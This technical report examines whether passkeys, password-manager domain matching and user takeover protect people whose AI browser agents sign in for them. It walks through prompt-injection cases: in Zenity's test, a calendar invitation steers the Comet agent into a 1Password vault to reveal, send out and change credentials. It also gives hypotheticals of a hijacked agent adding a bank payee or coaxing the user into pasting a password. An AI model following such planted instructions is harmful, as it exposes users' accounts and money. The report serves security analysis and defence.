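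### Malicious extensions and Passkeys Pwned

SquareX, a browser security company, presented an attack on passkeys at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2025. It used a malicious browser extension to replace the two functions that web pages call to create and use passkeys. SquareX says this works because the authenticator and the website have no secure channel of their own and rely on the browser to pass messages between them correctly. SecurityWeek reports that the attacker must first convince the victim to install the extension.

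According to SC Media's *WebAuthn API hijack could enable passkey login bypass*, the extension can make the passkey sign-in fail, so that the user falls back on a password. It can also lead the user to register a passkey again and interfere with the registration, so that the website can end up storing a public key whose matching private key belongs to the attacker.

*Unpacking Passkeys Pwned*, a reply published the same month, called SquareX's description of this as a "major passkey vulnerability" baseless. It pointed out that the attack works only if the victim has already been tricked into installing a malicious extension.

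The reply is right about the standard. Neither result takes an existing private key out of an authenticator or lets a lookalike site use the bank's passkey. W3C also describes this kind of attack, warning that malicious code in the website's script could replace the public key during registration, and that the proof of origin some authenticators supply can't rule this out. It adds that the attacker would have to interfere with every later sign-in, because the user's real authenticator doesn't hold the key the site now expects. One sign-in from a clean browser would fail and might reveal the attack.

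SquareX's point still matters in practice, because people do install malicious extensions and a passkey doesn't protect them from one. It matters more for browser agents, because those that run as extensions may already have the kind of access that SquareX's extension needed. An attacker who only steers the model is limited to the actions the agent offers, but one who replaces the extension's code, for example through a malicious update, could interfere with passkeys on any site where the extension can run.

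If malware compromises the browser, the server can't detect a false origin in the client data, because it has no other source for the origin. Passkeys still limit the damage somewhat. Trail of Bits notes that each signature needs a separate interaction with the authenticator, so malware can't sign in everywhere at once. The firm also recommends that people on untrusted devices use a passkey from a separate device with its own display, where they can check the request.

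The browser must also connect directly to the authenticator. W3C warns that if a third party carries the messages between them, the browser has to trust that party to enforce the limits on where each passkey works. The warning applies to an agent whose browser runs in the cloud while the user's passkeys stay on a phone or laptop.

### Hostile code on the real site

Security Boulevard's *Recap of Our Passkeys Pwned Talk at DEF CON* (2025), which carries SquareX's own account of its attack, says the attack also works without an extension on any site where an attacker can inject a script. An attacker could do this through a flaw that lets outsiders add code to the site's pages, or by compromising a script that the site loads from another company.

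When a hostile script runs on the real bank.example page, the browser, authenticator and server can all work correctly and still fail to stop the attack. The RP ID fits, the key exists and the signed origin is the expected one. The script could ask for a signature on a challenge from the attacker's own sign-in attempt and, if the user approved, send the response to the attacker. According to W3C, malicious code on an origin where a passkey works can potentially "invalidate any and all security guarantees" of WebAuthn.

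This may give the attacker the same signed-in session as credential phishing would, but it falls outside the definition used here because no site is pretending to be another. A passkey is tied to an address, and the browser treats all code running at that address as the bank's, whoever wrote it. An agent that can run scripts on the bank's page creates a similar risk even if the bank has secured its own code.

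### Subdomains

Any page on a subdomain of bank.example may use bank.example as its RP ID. If a bank has separate addresses for sign-in, payments and support, one passkey can therefore work on all of them, but the browser's check doesn't distinguish between those addresses.

Suppose the bank ran a promotion at offers.bank.example on an outside hosting service, then cancelled the service without removing the address from its DNS records. An attacker who takes over that address can put a fake login page there. The browser would accept the RP ID, the authenticator would find the key, and a deceived agent could obtain a valid signature if the user approved. The origin in the client data would be https://offers.bank.example, so only the server's origin check could prevent the sign-in.

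That check works if the server accepts only the exact addresses where it offers sign-in. W3C lets sites choose how they validate the origin, and a server that accepts every subdomain would let the attacker in. The bank could also have used login.bank.example as its RP ID from the start. The browser would then have refused the request from offers.bank.example, because login.bank.example is not a parent of that host. A passkey with the broader RP ID passes the structural test only if the bank controls all its subdomains or its server rejects the ones that shouldn't offer sign-in.

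Neither measure stops an attacker who takes over bank.example itself. They can get a certificate for the domain, and their page will have the origin that the bank's server expects.

### Related sites

Some organisations use several registrable domains, for example a different one in each country. WebAuthn Level 3 lets one passkey work across these domains through a feature called related origins. The site that owns the RP ID publishes a list of approved origins at a fixed address on its domain. When a page requests an RP ID that doesn't fit its address, a browser that supports this feature fetches the list over HTTPS and allows the request if the page's origin is on it.

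Browsers with this feature must support at least five different names, and W3C says they should also set an upper limit. Domain endings are ignored, so example.co.uk and example.de both count as "example". The sample list in the standard has ten origins but only four names.

A lookalike site can't add itself to the bank's list of approved domains, because the browser fetches the list from the real bank's domain. The risk is that the list is wrong or out of date. If the bank approves a domain and later lets its registration lapse, whoever registers it next can use it to request the bank's passkeys. An attacker who can change files on the bank's site could also add a domain to the list.

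The server's origin check is a second barrier here too, if the bank keeps a separate, current list of the origins it accepts. W3C also recommends that the prompt show both names, with wording such as "Sign in to otherExampleB.com with your passkey for exampleA.com?" This may help an attentive user, but it is a behavioural protection because it depends on the user knowing whether the two companies are related.

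### Servers that skip checks

A server that doesn't check the origin is still safe from bank-login.example as long as the browser and authenticator work properly, because they never produce a signature for that site. But it is exposed to a captured subdomain or a bad entry in the related-origins list. W3C describes the origin check as an extra layer of protection in case an authenticator fails to enforce its limits, but it may be the only remaining protection in these two cases.

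No other check makes up for a server that mishandles the challenge. The server must generate a random challenge that is hard to guess (W3C recommends at least 16 bytes) and accept only a response that contains the same value. If it accepts old challenges, anyone who obtains a signed response can submit it again, much like a stolen password. If the server doesn't verify the signature, it has no protection, because an attacker can forge the client data.

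A user or agent generally can't tell from the login page whether the server performs these checks, because the prompt looks the same and a genuine sign-in succeeds either way.

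## Can a browser agent sign in with a passkey?

An agent can open a bank's login page and click "Sign in with a passkey", but it usually can't finish signing in alone. The user has to approve the request before the authenticator signs anything, and this step is designed for a person with the device in front of them. Whether the agent can sign in depends on where its browser runs and who holds the private key.

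### Presence and verification

W3C calls the approval an authorisation gesture, which it defines as a physical interaction between the user and the authenticator. The simplest kind is a test of user presence, usually a touch, which shows only that somebody responded. User verification also checks who responded, for example with a fingerprint, a face scan or a PIN. According to *AI Agents Authentication* (Delitz, 2025), a site can require, prefer or discourage user verification.

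The site's only record of the gesture is the presence and verification flags in the signed data, and it has to trust the authenticator that set them. W3C allows authenticators to be made entirely of software and to keep keys on a server. When the user creates a passkey, the site can ask for attestation, which is evidence, usually signed, of what kind of authenticator made the key.

Verification doesn't identify a particular person either. W3C notes that several people who know the same PIN count as one user. By the same logic, an agent that knows the PIN would look like the user to the site.

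Software can hold a passkey and set the user-presence and user-verification flags without a person's involvement. Delitz, who writes for the passkey company Corbado, therefore goes too far in saying it is "technically impossible by design" for agents running on servers to use passkeys directly. The claim is fair for a passkey stored on the user's laptop behind a fingerprint reader.

### An agent in the user's own browser

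Passkeys are easiest to use when the agent works in the browser on the user's own computer. The agent opens bank.example and clicks the passkey button, the browser checks the address, and the operating system shows its prompt. The user touches the sensor and the agent carries on in the signed-in page. The passkey still works only on the real site, and a person still approves each use. But the user has to be there, so the agent can't do the job overnight.

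The prompt appears outside the web page, where an agent confined to browser tabs can't click. But some agents control the whole desktop and might be able to press an "OK" button or type a PIN they had learned. An attacker steering such an agent could approve a sign-in at the real bank, though not at a fake one. Requiring a fingerprint or a button press on a physical security key avoids this problem, since a mouse click can't replace either.

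### A browser in the cloud

A cloud browser has no sensor the user can touch and no direct connection to the passkeys on the user's laptop. In *What are passkeys for AI agents?*, Giordano calls agents and passkeys "incompatible by design today". He co-founded Notte, which sells cloud browsers, so he has no commercial reason to exaggerate the difficulty.

Many passkeys sync between a user's devices, but Chrome must enrol a device before it can use any passkey held by Google's cloud authenticator, according to Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Chrome does this by registering the device with two key pairs protected by the device's security chip. A freshly started cloud browser hasn't been enrolled, so it can't use these passkeys. A provider might be able to enrol a permanent machine for each user, but that machine could then request signatures with all of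 the user's synced passkeys, not only the one the task needs.

### Signing in by phone

People often sign in on a computer that doesn't have their passkey by scanning a QR code with a phone that does. The rules prevent users from signing in on a cloud browser this way, even though they could see its QR code in the agent's window and scan it.

The FIDO Alliance is the industry body that develops passkey standards together with W3C. The FIDO Alliance's *Proximity Exchange Protocol* (2026) sets out the procedure:

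1. The browser shows a QR code containing a new public key and a 16-byte secret.
2. The phone scans the code and broadcasts a short encrypted message over Bluetooth.
3. The computer running the browser picks up the broadcast and decrypts it with a key derived from the QR secret. The message contains a 10-byte random number and the identity of a relay server on the internet.
4. The browser contacts the phone through that server and proves that it received the broadcast.
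5. The browser sends its sign-in request, the user approves on the phone, and the signature comes back.

The proof in step 4 comes from the way the two sides calculate their shared key:

shared key = HKDF(QR secret, broadcast message)

HKDF is a standard function for deriving keys. Without the broadcast, the browser can't identify which relay server to contact or calculate the shared key. Guessing the random number could take up to 2⁸⁰ tries.

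When the browser runs in a data centre, the procedure stops at step 3. The phone's broadcast reaches the user's laptop, which only displays the browser, but the computer running it is out of range. Linking the phone to the cloud browser in advance wouldn't help, because a linked phone needs no new QR code but still sends a fresh broadcast that the browser's computer must receive. The protocol is a working draft from July 2026, but the Bluetooth check is older. Corbado reports that the full procedure last appeared as a Proposed Standard in version 2.3 of CTAP, the protocol between browsers and authenticators.

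The Bluetooth check is meant to stop an attack that comparing addresses can't. An attacker opens the real bank.example in their own browser, chooses to sign in by phone and copies the QR code onto a fake page. If the victim scans the code, the phone has the right key and the address matches, because the request comes from a browser on the bank's real site. The victim's approval would then sign the attacker in if there were no Bluetooth check. The FIDO Alliance explains that the check means the attacker would also need to control a Bluetooth radio near the victim.

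The phone cannot distinguish a cloud browser from this attacker's browser, because both are distant computers requesting a signature. *Is the BLE advertisement message really necessary?* (Zhao and Cappalli, 2023) discusses whether developers could do without the Bluetooth broadcast. Cappalli, who also contributed to the protocol, replied that QR codes don't prove proximity, since a person can scan one from afar and software can display one in a remote session.

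An agent provider could in principle install a helper on the user's laptop to receive the broadcast and forward it to the cloud. The helper would then be the nearby radio that the attack requires. The phone would approve a sign-in in a remote browser, and the user would have to trust the provider to report the right site.

### Workarounds

Providers and developers have found other ways to get agents into accounts that use passkeys. Each gives up something different.

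| Arrangement | Does the passkey's tie to the site survive? | Does a person approve? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent uses a password instead | No | Not necessarily |
| The user signs in once and the agent reuses the session | At the first sign-in | At the first sign-in |
| Software holds a passkey for the agent | Yes, while the key stays secret | No |
| A host keeps the passkey on its servers | Yes, if the browser reports the site correctly | Only if the host asks |
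| The user signs in and grants a limited token | For the user's sign-in | Yes, if the agent can't press the button |

Giordano recommends the first two for most agents today. Many sites accept either a passkey or a password, so the user can leave the password active and let the agent use it. This lets the agent sign in but leaves the password open to phishing.

In the second arrangement, a person completes the passkey step in the cloud browser, and the provider saves the resulting cookies for later runs. Giordano describes enrolling the passkey through Notte's viewer but doesn't say where the private key is stored. Another vendor, Browser Use, copies the cookies from the user's Chrome profile to the agent's browser, so the passkey doesn't have to work in the cloud. With either method, the agent can return to the site without anyone's approval until the site requires the passkey again.

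**Software authenticators.** Playwright is a widely used browser-testing tool, and its *Credentials* documentation describes a software authenticator. A developer gives it a private key and the domain the key belongs to, and it answers passkey requests from web pages without any hardware. Developers use it to test their own login pages, but an agent's browser could use the same technique. A lookalike page should still not receive a passkey response, provided the software applies the usual domain-matching rules.

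The private key is the weak point of this arrangement. Authsignal, a company that sells sign-in services, warns that Playwright's saved browser state can include the key, and tells developers to treat the file as a secret. If an attacker got an agent with access to local files to send them this file, they could sign the bank's challenges on their own computer and give https://bank.example as the origin, bypassing the browser's checks. The arrangement would then fail the structural test, because the attacker could steal and reuse the passkey much like a password.

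Hardware can prevent this by never releasing the key. Giordano describes platforms that give each cloud browser a virtual version of a computer's security chip, which holds a passkey for the agent alone, but says they are still rare. The user can remove this separate passkey from the account without losing their own. But a site normally treats every passkey on an account as the user's, so the agent gets access to the whole account.

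**Passkeys on a host's servers.** The password manager company Dashlane creates and uses passkeys inside an enclave, an isolated part of a cloud server, and the private key never leaves it. An agent's host could do the same, so that a hijacked agent could request a signature but never obtain the key. This design passes the structural test for the key itself, but the enclave has no access to the web page, so something outside it must identify the site correctly. Dashlane's technology chief said in April 2026 that the company had been working towards secure passkey use by agents with this kind of technology.

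Delitz favours keeping the passkey with the user and giving the agent a less powerful token through OAuth, an established standard for letting one application act in a user's account at another. The agent sends the user to the service's login page, where the user signs in with a passkey and sees the permissions the agent is requesting. If the user agrees, the service issues a token limited to those permissions. At GitHub, for example, the token might let the agent read code, but deleting a repository would require the user to sign in with the passkey again.

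This arrangement keeps both the tie to the real site and the human approval, and it's the only one of the five that also limits what the agent can do afterwards. But the token works with a service's programming interface, which many sites that people want agents to use don't offer to customers. It also relies on the user, not the agent, to give approval. Hossen's hijacked agent pressed "Approve access" itself, and attackers also trick people into approving such requests.

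### Support in late 2026

Agent products mostly still sign in with passwords. As of August 2026, the help page for 1Password for Claude says the service fills usernames, passwords and one-time codes, but "Passkeys are not currently supported." A separate developer version works with the cloud browser company Browserbase. It shows the approval prompt on the user's computer while the browser runs in the cloud, which is roughly what a passkey for a cloud agent would need. But *How AI agents can log in without seeing your passwords*, a developer's guide, lists passkeys as unsupported in that version too.

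1Password also locks its browser extension while Claude controls the browser. The user can't use the extension to sign in to other sites until they close Claude's tab group. The lock presumably covers passkeys stored in 1Password, so a user who wanted to step in and approve a passkey sign-in would need a passkey stored elsewhere, such as on a phone.

The standards allow other products to behave differently. Google's Gemini in Chrome works in the user's own browser, so the ordinary passkey prompt can reach the user unless Google blocks it during agent tasks. OpenAI's cloud browser runs away from the user's device, so it would need one of the workarounds or a link to that device that the phone protocol doesn't provide.

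### The prompt names the site but not the purpose

Suppose the user asks an agent to pay the electricity bill from their bank account. While doing this, the agent reads a planted instruction to add a new payee and send it money. The agent then opens the real bank.example and requests a passkey sign-in. The user sees the bank's name, as expected, and touches the sensor. The browser, the authenticator and the bank's server all work correctly, but the hijacked agent now has a signed-in session.

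W3C says consent includes "reading and understanding prompts". But the prompt it describes shows the account and some information about the requesting site, not why the agent wants to sign in, so even a careful user can't object to the purpose. The signed data has no standard field for the task either. Signing in by phone adds little information about the task. For example, the QR code includes a two-letter hint that indicates whether the request is for a sign-in or a new passkey, but not the agent's reason for making it.

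The agent can't supply the user's fingerprint, so it can't give the approval itself. But unlike the passkey's tie to the site, the approval step relies on the user's judgement to stop a sign-in they wouldn't have wanted, and the user has very little information on which to base that judgement.

### The FIDO Alliance's work on agents

Shikiar, the FIDO Alliance's chief executive, acknowledges that the internet's sign-in systems assume "a human is at the keyboard". In April 2026 the FIDO Alliance (2026) announced work on standards for agents. The standards are meant to let users authorise specific agent actions in a way that resists phishing, let services verify that an agent is acting for a signed-in user and within set limits, and let agents make purchases within boundaries the user controls. The first aim is most relevant to the missing purpose, because it would tie the user's approval to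 an action as well as a site.

A new working group, with chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, is developing technical extensions and best practices for agent sign-in. The FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* says the group wants agents to sign in without holding the user's raw credentials, and wants users to be able to see what agents did and withdraw their access.

A second group, chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa, is working on payments. It began with two contributed specifications, Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, developed with Google. The April announcement lists no comparable starting draft for sign-in. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), published in September, Shikiar said it was still unresolved who is behind an agent's transaction and how anyone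 could confirm it.

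## Does a password manager's domain check still hold when an agent drives the browser?

A password can be entered on any site, but a password manager limits where it fills one in. It stores logins in an encrypted vault and uses domain matching to fill each login only on pages whose address matches the saved one. How well this protects an agent's user depends on how strict the match is and whether the agent can get the password another way.

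### How closely the addresses must agree

By default, 1Password matches logins to sites by registrable domain, so a login saved for https://appleid.apple.com also appears on https://developer.apple.com. It also appears on https://icloud.com because 1Password adds its own rules for sites that belong to the same organisation. The user can instead set a login to fill only on the exact host, including the port, which treats www.apple.com and apple.com as different sites. The strictest rule would compare the whole origin, including the scheme.

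Suppose the user has saved a login for https://auth.example.com. The table shows which of five pages would receive it under each rule.

| Page | Same registrable domain | Same host and port | Same origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| https://auth.example.com | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| https://support.example.com | Yes | No | No |
| https://auth.example.com:8443 | Yes | No | No |
| http://auth.example.com | Yes | Depends on the software | No |
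| https://auth.example.com.login-help.example | No | No | No |

Every rule rejects the last address, which belongs to login-help.example. The result for the plain-HTTP page is less clear. The page's host is correct, but http defaults to port 80 and https to port 443, so the result depends on whether the software takes default ports into account when the address omits them. 1Password's guide to these settings covers domains, hosts and ports but doesn't mention the scheme.

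Domain matching should protect against the six flaws in CredLeakBench that concern the site's name or identity. Unlike a passkey, it wouldn't by itself protect against plain HTTP or a certificate warning, because the hostname is correct in both cases. That gap matters because plain HTTP was the flaw that most models missed in the benchmark.

Matching on the registrable domain also relies on the Public Suffix List to separate the customers of a hosting service such as github.io. 1Password keeps an additional list of domains whose subdomains it treats as unrelated. If a hosting service is on neither list, its customers' pages all match one another.

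Subdomains are a problem even when one company owns them all. If an attacker took over the abandoned promotion page at offers.bank.example from the passkey discussion, a password manager on its default setting would fill in the password there, and the bank could not tell later which page had received it. 1Password acknowledges that a malicious subdomain could expose a login. However, it won't fill a login into an embedded frame whose origin doesn't match the saved address.

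1Password's browser extension can sign users in to 1Password.com automatically, and it used to accept sign-in requests from any hostname on a list of domains that 1Password controlled. A researcher, Guy Fischman, pointed out that some of those hostnames served marketing pages built on other companies' platforms. 1Password said nobody had compromised those pages, but it narrowed the list to the pages that handle sign-in. A bank's domain probably also contains pages that have nothing to do with signing in, and the default rule would fill the bank password on any of them that had a login form.

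### A password can still be copied

Unlike a passkey, a password manager gives the page the secret itself, and any script running there can read it.

People can also bypass the domain check, which a browser doesn't allow with a passkey. The easiest way is to copy and paste the password. 1Password says that users may not understand why it hasn't filled in a login on a fake page, and may paste it in themselves. In January 2026, the company began adding a warning for this, which *Introducing stronger phishing protection in 1Password* (1P_Blake, 2026) calls "a gentle nudge". Users can ignore it or turn it off, as a 1Password employee explained on the company's forum to David W (2026), who found the warning inconvenient.

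A user can also get around the domain check by editing the saved address. If 1Password doesn't suggest the correct login during a Claude task, it advises the user to check the saved website, change it to the sign-in page's address and try again. This is reasonable advice when a bank has moved its login page. But the suggestion would also be missing on a phishing page, and following the same steps there would add the attacker's address to the login.

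1Password's approval prompt for Claude has a search bar, so the user can pick an item that 1Password didn't suggest. However, 1Password says it fills an item only on a page that matches the websites saved with that item. If so, picking the bank login while Claude is on bank-login.example wouldn't fill the password there unless the user also edited the saved address.

### How 1Password for Claude signs in

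1Password for Claude is the best-documented example of agentic autofill. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported its launch on 16 July. It is a beta for Macs and paid Claude plans, according to Anthropic's *Get started with 1Password for Claude*, and it needs a desktop app and a browser extension from each company. 1Password describes the process as follows:

1. **Pairing.** The Claude app asks to connect. 1Password uses the operating system's code-signing checks to confirm that the app is genuine and comes from Anthropic, then asks the user to approve the connection. It remembers this pairing.
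2. **Session keys.** For each new agent session, 1Password issues a separate set of keys. Every later request must prove that it comes from a session that holds them.
3. **Request.** At a login page, Claude describes what it wants to do, such as sign in to example.com, and may add a reason. 1Password treats all of this as unverified. It uses the description only to look for suitable logins and to show the user what Claude wrote.
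4. **Prompt.** The 1Password desktop app shows the request with a suggested login. The user can approve it, choose another login or refuse, and confirms the choice with a fingerprint or similar check.
5. **Delivery.** The desktop app encrypts the approved login and sends it to the 1Password browser extension. The software that passes the message along can't read it, and the extension keeps the login encrypted in memory.
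6. **Filling.** Claude stops reading the page. The extension fills in the login if the page matches.
7. **Submission.** The extension submits the form and checks that the submission went through. Claude starts reading again only when 1Password reports the result.
8. **Clearing.** If the submission fails, the extension removes the filled values before it reports the failure.

Claude learns the item's title, username and saved websites, and whether the sign-in worked. It doesn't receive the password or the one-time code. The pause in step 6 keeps the filled password out of the screenshots and page text that Claude works from. Engadget's *You can now grant Claude access to your 1Password credentials* reports that 1Password also scans the page after every fill for secrets left behind.

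In the fake electricity bill example, Claude could follow the link to power-billing.example and request the login for power.example, either because it mistook one site for the other or because it obeyed a planted instruction. The prompt could then show the user's real power company login, and the user might well approve it. Even after both mistakes, the password should not reach the page, because the extension checks the page's actual address, not Claude's description of it.

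This could even help Claude pay the real bill, because once the user has approved the login, Claude can see the website saved with it and could try again at power.example.

The approval appears to cover a session rather than a single fill. The extension keeps approved logins until the task is complete or the browser closes, for at most nine hours, and Claude can list them during that time. A hijacked Claude might therefore be able to reuse an approved login without a new prompt, though only on a matching page. It would need the user's approval for any other login.

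### The risks 1Password accepts

1Password lists four risks that this design doesn't remove. An attacker who can already run programs on the user's Mac can interfere with the protections. A compromised Claude app could send false requests, although each would still need the user's approval. Once the extension has filled and submitted a form, the website and any script on the page have the password. 1Password also doesn't control what the agent does in the account after sign-in.

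The third risk is more serious for agents that can run their own scripts on web pages. Suppose an attacker gets such an agent to add a script to the real login page and then request the login. The address matches, the user has a good reason to approve, and the agent stops reading the page as it should. But the script keeps running and can send the password to the attacker as soon as the extension fills it in. The password works until the user changes it, whereas such a script could get only a single signature from a passkey. An agent that can only click and type can't add the script.

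The pause also depends on Anthropic's software, since 1Password can't stop another company's extension from taking a screenshot. The protection is structural only if that software enforces the pause regardless of the model's output. 1Password describes the pause as part of how the two products work together, which suggests that the software does enforce it this way.

### Agentic Mode

An ordinary password manager places buttons and menus in web pages, and an agent could click them to fill a login without sending a request or showing the user a prompt. 1Password's Agentic Mode removes its suggestions and notifications from any tab that an agent is driving. According to Anthropic, this happens even if the user has never connected 1Password to Claude.

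The extension has to recognise the agent, however. Engadget reports that Agentic Mode worked only with Claude at launch, with other agents to follow. An agent that 1Password doesn't recognise would see the same menus a person sees.

### Asking each time or once per site

1Password's earlier version for cloud browsers, which opened to Browserbase customers on 8 October 2025 (1Password, 2025), has a similar approval step. According to 1Password's developer documentation, the desktop app shows a prompt for each autofill request and, if the user approves, encrypts the login and sends it to a 1Password extension in the cloud browser. Both sides change their keys after every fill, so a later break-in shouldn't expose earlier logins.

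Browserbase can't see a list of the user's logins, but it may be able to tell whether the user has a login for a site even if they refuse the request. The password has to appear at least briefly in a page on Browserbase's computer, so the user must trust that computer too.

On 22 October 2026, 1Password (2026) announced 1Password for Agents, which extends the idea to more products, including Meta's Muse, OpenAI's ChatGPT Work and the Grok Bot. Each agent identifies itself with its own digital key, and the user approves the request on their own device. Several integrations were not yet available at launch. For the 2025 version, 1Password promised that fills would be "always authorized by a person". It promises less in the new product's FAQ, where it says that how often users have to approve access "may vary by integration".

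According to Google's help page *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, Gemini needs the user's permission before it first uses Google Password Manager to sign in to a site. The permission lasts until the user removes the site from Chrome's "Gemini can sign in for you" list. Google says the password manager doesn't share passwords with Gemini, but the help page doesn't explain how the password manager matches sites to saved passwords or how Chrome hides a filled password from the agent.

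| Product | Where the browser runs | How long permission lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 1Password for Claude | The user's Mac | Until the agent session ends |
| 1Password with Browserbase | Browserbase's cloud | One autofill request |
| 1Password for Agents | Depends on the agent | Depends on the agent |
| Gemini in Chrome | The user's computer | Until the user removes the site |

A standing permission makes it easier for a hijacked agent to sign in to the real site, but not to send the password to a fake one, provided the password manager still checks the address. If the user has already allowed Gemini to sign in to bank.example, a planted instruction could make it start a sign-in there without another password prompt. Google says Gemini is meant to ask for confirmation before it opens sites with highly sensitive financial data, but that depends on Gemini recognising the situation.

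With 1Password for Claude, an attacker would need the user to approve access again in each session. This gives the user more chances to notice an unexpected sign-in. But the user has to be available, and someone who approves many requests a day may stop reading them.

### A way into the vault through its own website

Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes the most serious published attack on this kind of arrangement, which did not require the password manager to fill a login on the wrong site. The test used Comet, the Perplexity browser that also helped fill in Guardio's fake bank page. Perplexity and 1Password had announced a partnership in September 2025, and Comet users could install the 1Password extension.

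The researchers sent a calendar invitation with ordinary meeting details at the top and instructions for the agent much further down. When the user asked Comet to deal with the meeting, the agent followed those instructions to 1Password's website, where customers can view their vaults. The extension was unlocked, so it signed the agent in automatically. By default it could stay unlocked for up to eight hours. The agent searched for a login, opened it, clicked to reveal the password and then loaded one of the researchers' web addresses with the username and password added to it. The user didn't have to click anything after the original request.

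In a second version, the agent took over the whole 1Password account. It opened the account settings, let the extension fill in the current password and changed it to one the researchers had chosen. It then sent them the email address and the Secret Key, a long code that 1Password requires along with the password on a new device. Two-factor authentication would have kept the researchers from signing in with these details, but it wouldn't have prevented the first theft, which happened in a session that was already open.

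Domain matching worked throughout. The extension filled the account password only on 1Password's own site. But the vault's website shows saved passwords as text that an agent can read, so Comet failed the structural test.

Zenity reported the attack to both companies on 3 November 2025. Three weeks later, 1Password concluded that it wasn't a vulnerability in its product. The company replied publicly on 30 January 2026 in *Security advisory for AI-assisted browsing interactions with the 1Password browser extension* (Hall and Sen, 2026). It wrote that the attack bypassed none of its security controls and that the extension does only what a signed-in user could do.

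That is accurate, but it's also the weakness the attack exploited. Automatic sign-in is convenient because the person at an unlocked browser is normally its owner. When an agent operates the browser, whoever wrote the calendar invitation may be choosing the agent's actions.

1Password added a setting that turns off automatic sign-in to its website. Zenity also recommends turning on a prompt before the extension fills a login, and says the two settings together would have made the attack impossible. Using both makes sense because a signed-out agent could otherwise try to have the extension fill in the account password.

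Perplexity announced its own changes on 13 February 2026. It improved its detection of such instructions, made Comet ask for confirmation more often and let users block the agent from chosen sites. Zenity considers site blocking the strongest of these measures because it works regardless of what the agent has read. Blocking 1Password's website would have stopped both versions of the attack.

Users had to turn on the block and both 1Password settings themselves, so they were exposed by default, as Zenity Labs noted when the report came out. Agentic Mode, released five months later, is on by default. 1Password says it lets agents reach only approved logins, which should also rule out this route. However, the technical description mentions removing the extension's menus from pages but does not mention automatic sign-in to the vault's website.

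### Tricking a password manager into filling

A password manager also relies on the user to decide when to fill in a form, and clickjacking tricks the user into doing so. Marek Tóth, an independent security researcher, presented a new version of this attack at DEF CON in August 2025. Many password managers insert their menus into the web page, so a script on the page can make a menu invisible and place it under something harmless, such as the button that closes a cookie notice. A user who clicks the button unknowingly tells the password manager to fill in a form. All 11 browser extensions that Tóth tested were vulnerable, according to The Hacker News (2025).

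On an ordinary malicious site, the attacker could collect only the kinds of data that password managers will fill anywhere, such as names, addresses and, in some products, card numbers. To get a login, the attacker needed a flaw that let them run a script on the real site or one of its subdomains. With such a flaw, a single click could expose a password in 10 of the 11 products and a one-time code in 9. In some circumstances, the attacker could also exploit a passkey sign-in in 8 of the products.

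The attack made users fill logins they hadn't meant to, but it didn't make a password manager send a login to an unrelated domain. The Hacker News describes it as a fake site with a hidden login form, which could give the impression that any fake site can collect passwords this way. 1Password says that, for its own product, an attacker can't get the contents of a login without also compromising a site that matches it. Each click fills at most one item from the vault. A captured one-time code expires after 30 seconds, and an attacker who exploits a passkey gets one signature but not the private key.

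The default match on the registrable domain made the attack easier. Tóth found that every product filled logins on all subdomains as well as on the main site, so the attacker needed only a flaw on any one of those sites. Exact-host matching would have left far fewer pages to search for one.

Companies disagreed about the remedy. Bitwarden released a fix within weeks. 1Password tested several technical fixes and concluded that attackers could evade them or that they would break legitimate sites, so it gave users the option of a confirmation prompt before each fill. 1Password says in *Manage autofill confirmation prompts* that a malicious page can't hide this prompt. If a site blocks pop-ups, the prompt doesn't appear and the extension doesn't fill the form. The CERT Coordination Center concluded in *Multiple Password Managers Vulnerable to Clickjacking Attacks* (2025) that websites, password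 managers and users all had to act, because none of them could remove the problem alone.

The Hacker News advised readers to turn autofill off and copy their passwords until fixes arrived. This would stop clickjacking but also remove the domain check, and 1Password argues that most users would be less safe. The advice is even worse for someone who uses an agent if it leads them to paste the password into the task, where the model can read it.

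A page can disguise the extension's menu as a cookie notice and trick an agent into clicking it, just as it can trick a person. Agentic Mode should prevent this for the agents it recognises, because the extension removes the menu.

### What an attacker can make the agent do

The domain check holds even if an attacker chooses every click and keystroke in a 1Password for Claude session, provided the agent can only click and type. The extension won't fill the form on the phishing site power-billing.example, even if the user approves the request. The agent can't type a password it has never seen, and Agentic Mode gives it no menu to click.

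The domain check also stops the relay attack on one-time codes, as long as 1Password generates them. 1Password applies the same check to the password and the code, so the fake page receives neither. If the site emails its codes, a hijacked agent might read one in the inbox and enter it on the fake page, but the attacker still wouldn't have the password.

The domain check holds in fewer cases than passkeys do. With the default setting, it holds only if every page on the registrable domain is trustworthy. If the login is set to match the exact host, only that host must be trustworthy. In both cases, the connection must also be secure, and the agent must not be able to run scripts on the login page or open the vault. In Zenity's test, Comet met the first two of these three further conditions but was able to open the vault.

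The user's approval can stop a hijacked agent from signing in to the real bank if the user notices that the task didn't call for signing in. But the approval prompt shows the agent's own reason for the request, which an attacker who controls the agent can write.

The user can also bypass the domain check. If 1Password doesn't fill the password on a phishing site, a hijacked agent could tell the user that 1Password isn't working on the power company's new website and ask them to update the saved address or enter the password by hand. The extension will accept the edited address, and a user who pastes the password will see at most a warning.

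## What is protected when the agent pauses and the user types the password?

A password manager checks the page's address against a saved one before filling in a password. In a takeover, the agent pauses and the user types the password, often with no software checking the address. Takeover needs no vault or cooperation from the website, so the user can enter the password on almost any login page, including a fake one.

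Agent makers can promise that the model never sees a password typed during a takeover and that the password reaches only the right site. Takeover can keep the password from the model, but it leaves the user to do most of the checking that the site is right, and the agent may have chosen the page the user is looking at.

### Taking over a remote browser

OpenAI used the simplest design in ChatGPT agent, which it has since retired. The agent worked in a virtual browser on OpenAI's computers and read pages through screenshots. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, when a task required a login, the agent paused and asked the user to take control of that browser. The user typed the password into the remote page and handed control back. OpenAI took no screenshots while the user had control, and the agent then tried to continue from where it had stopped.

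This pause kept passwords from the model and out of OpenAI's records. OpenAI stored the agent's screenshots with the conversation until the user deleted it, so a password in a screenshot could have been kept for months. A limited number of staff and outside contractors could view the screenshots for purposes such as investigating abuse.

The protection depended on when the user handed control back. Someone who clicked "show password" and returned control before submitting the form could have left the password visible in the next screenshot. OpenAI's help page mentions no step that clears a half-finished form. 1Password's extension, by comparison, clears the values it filled in if the sign-in fails.

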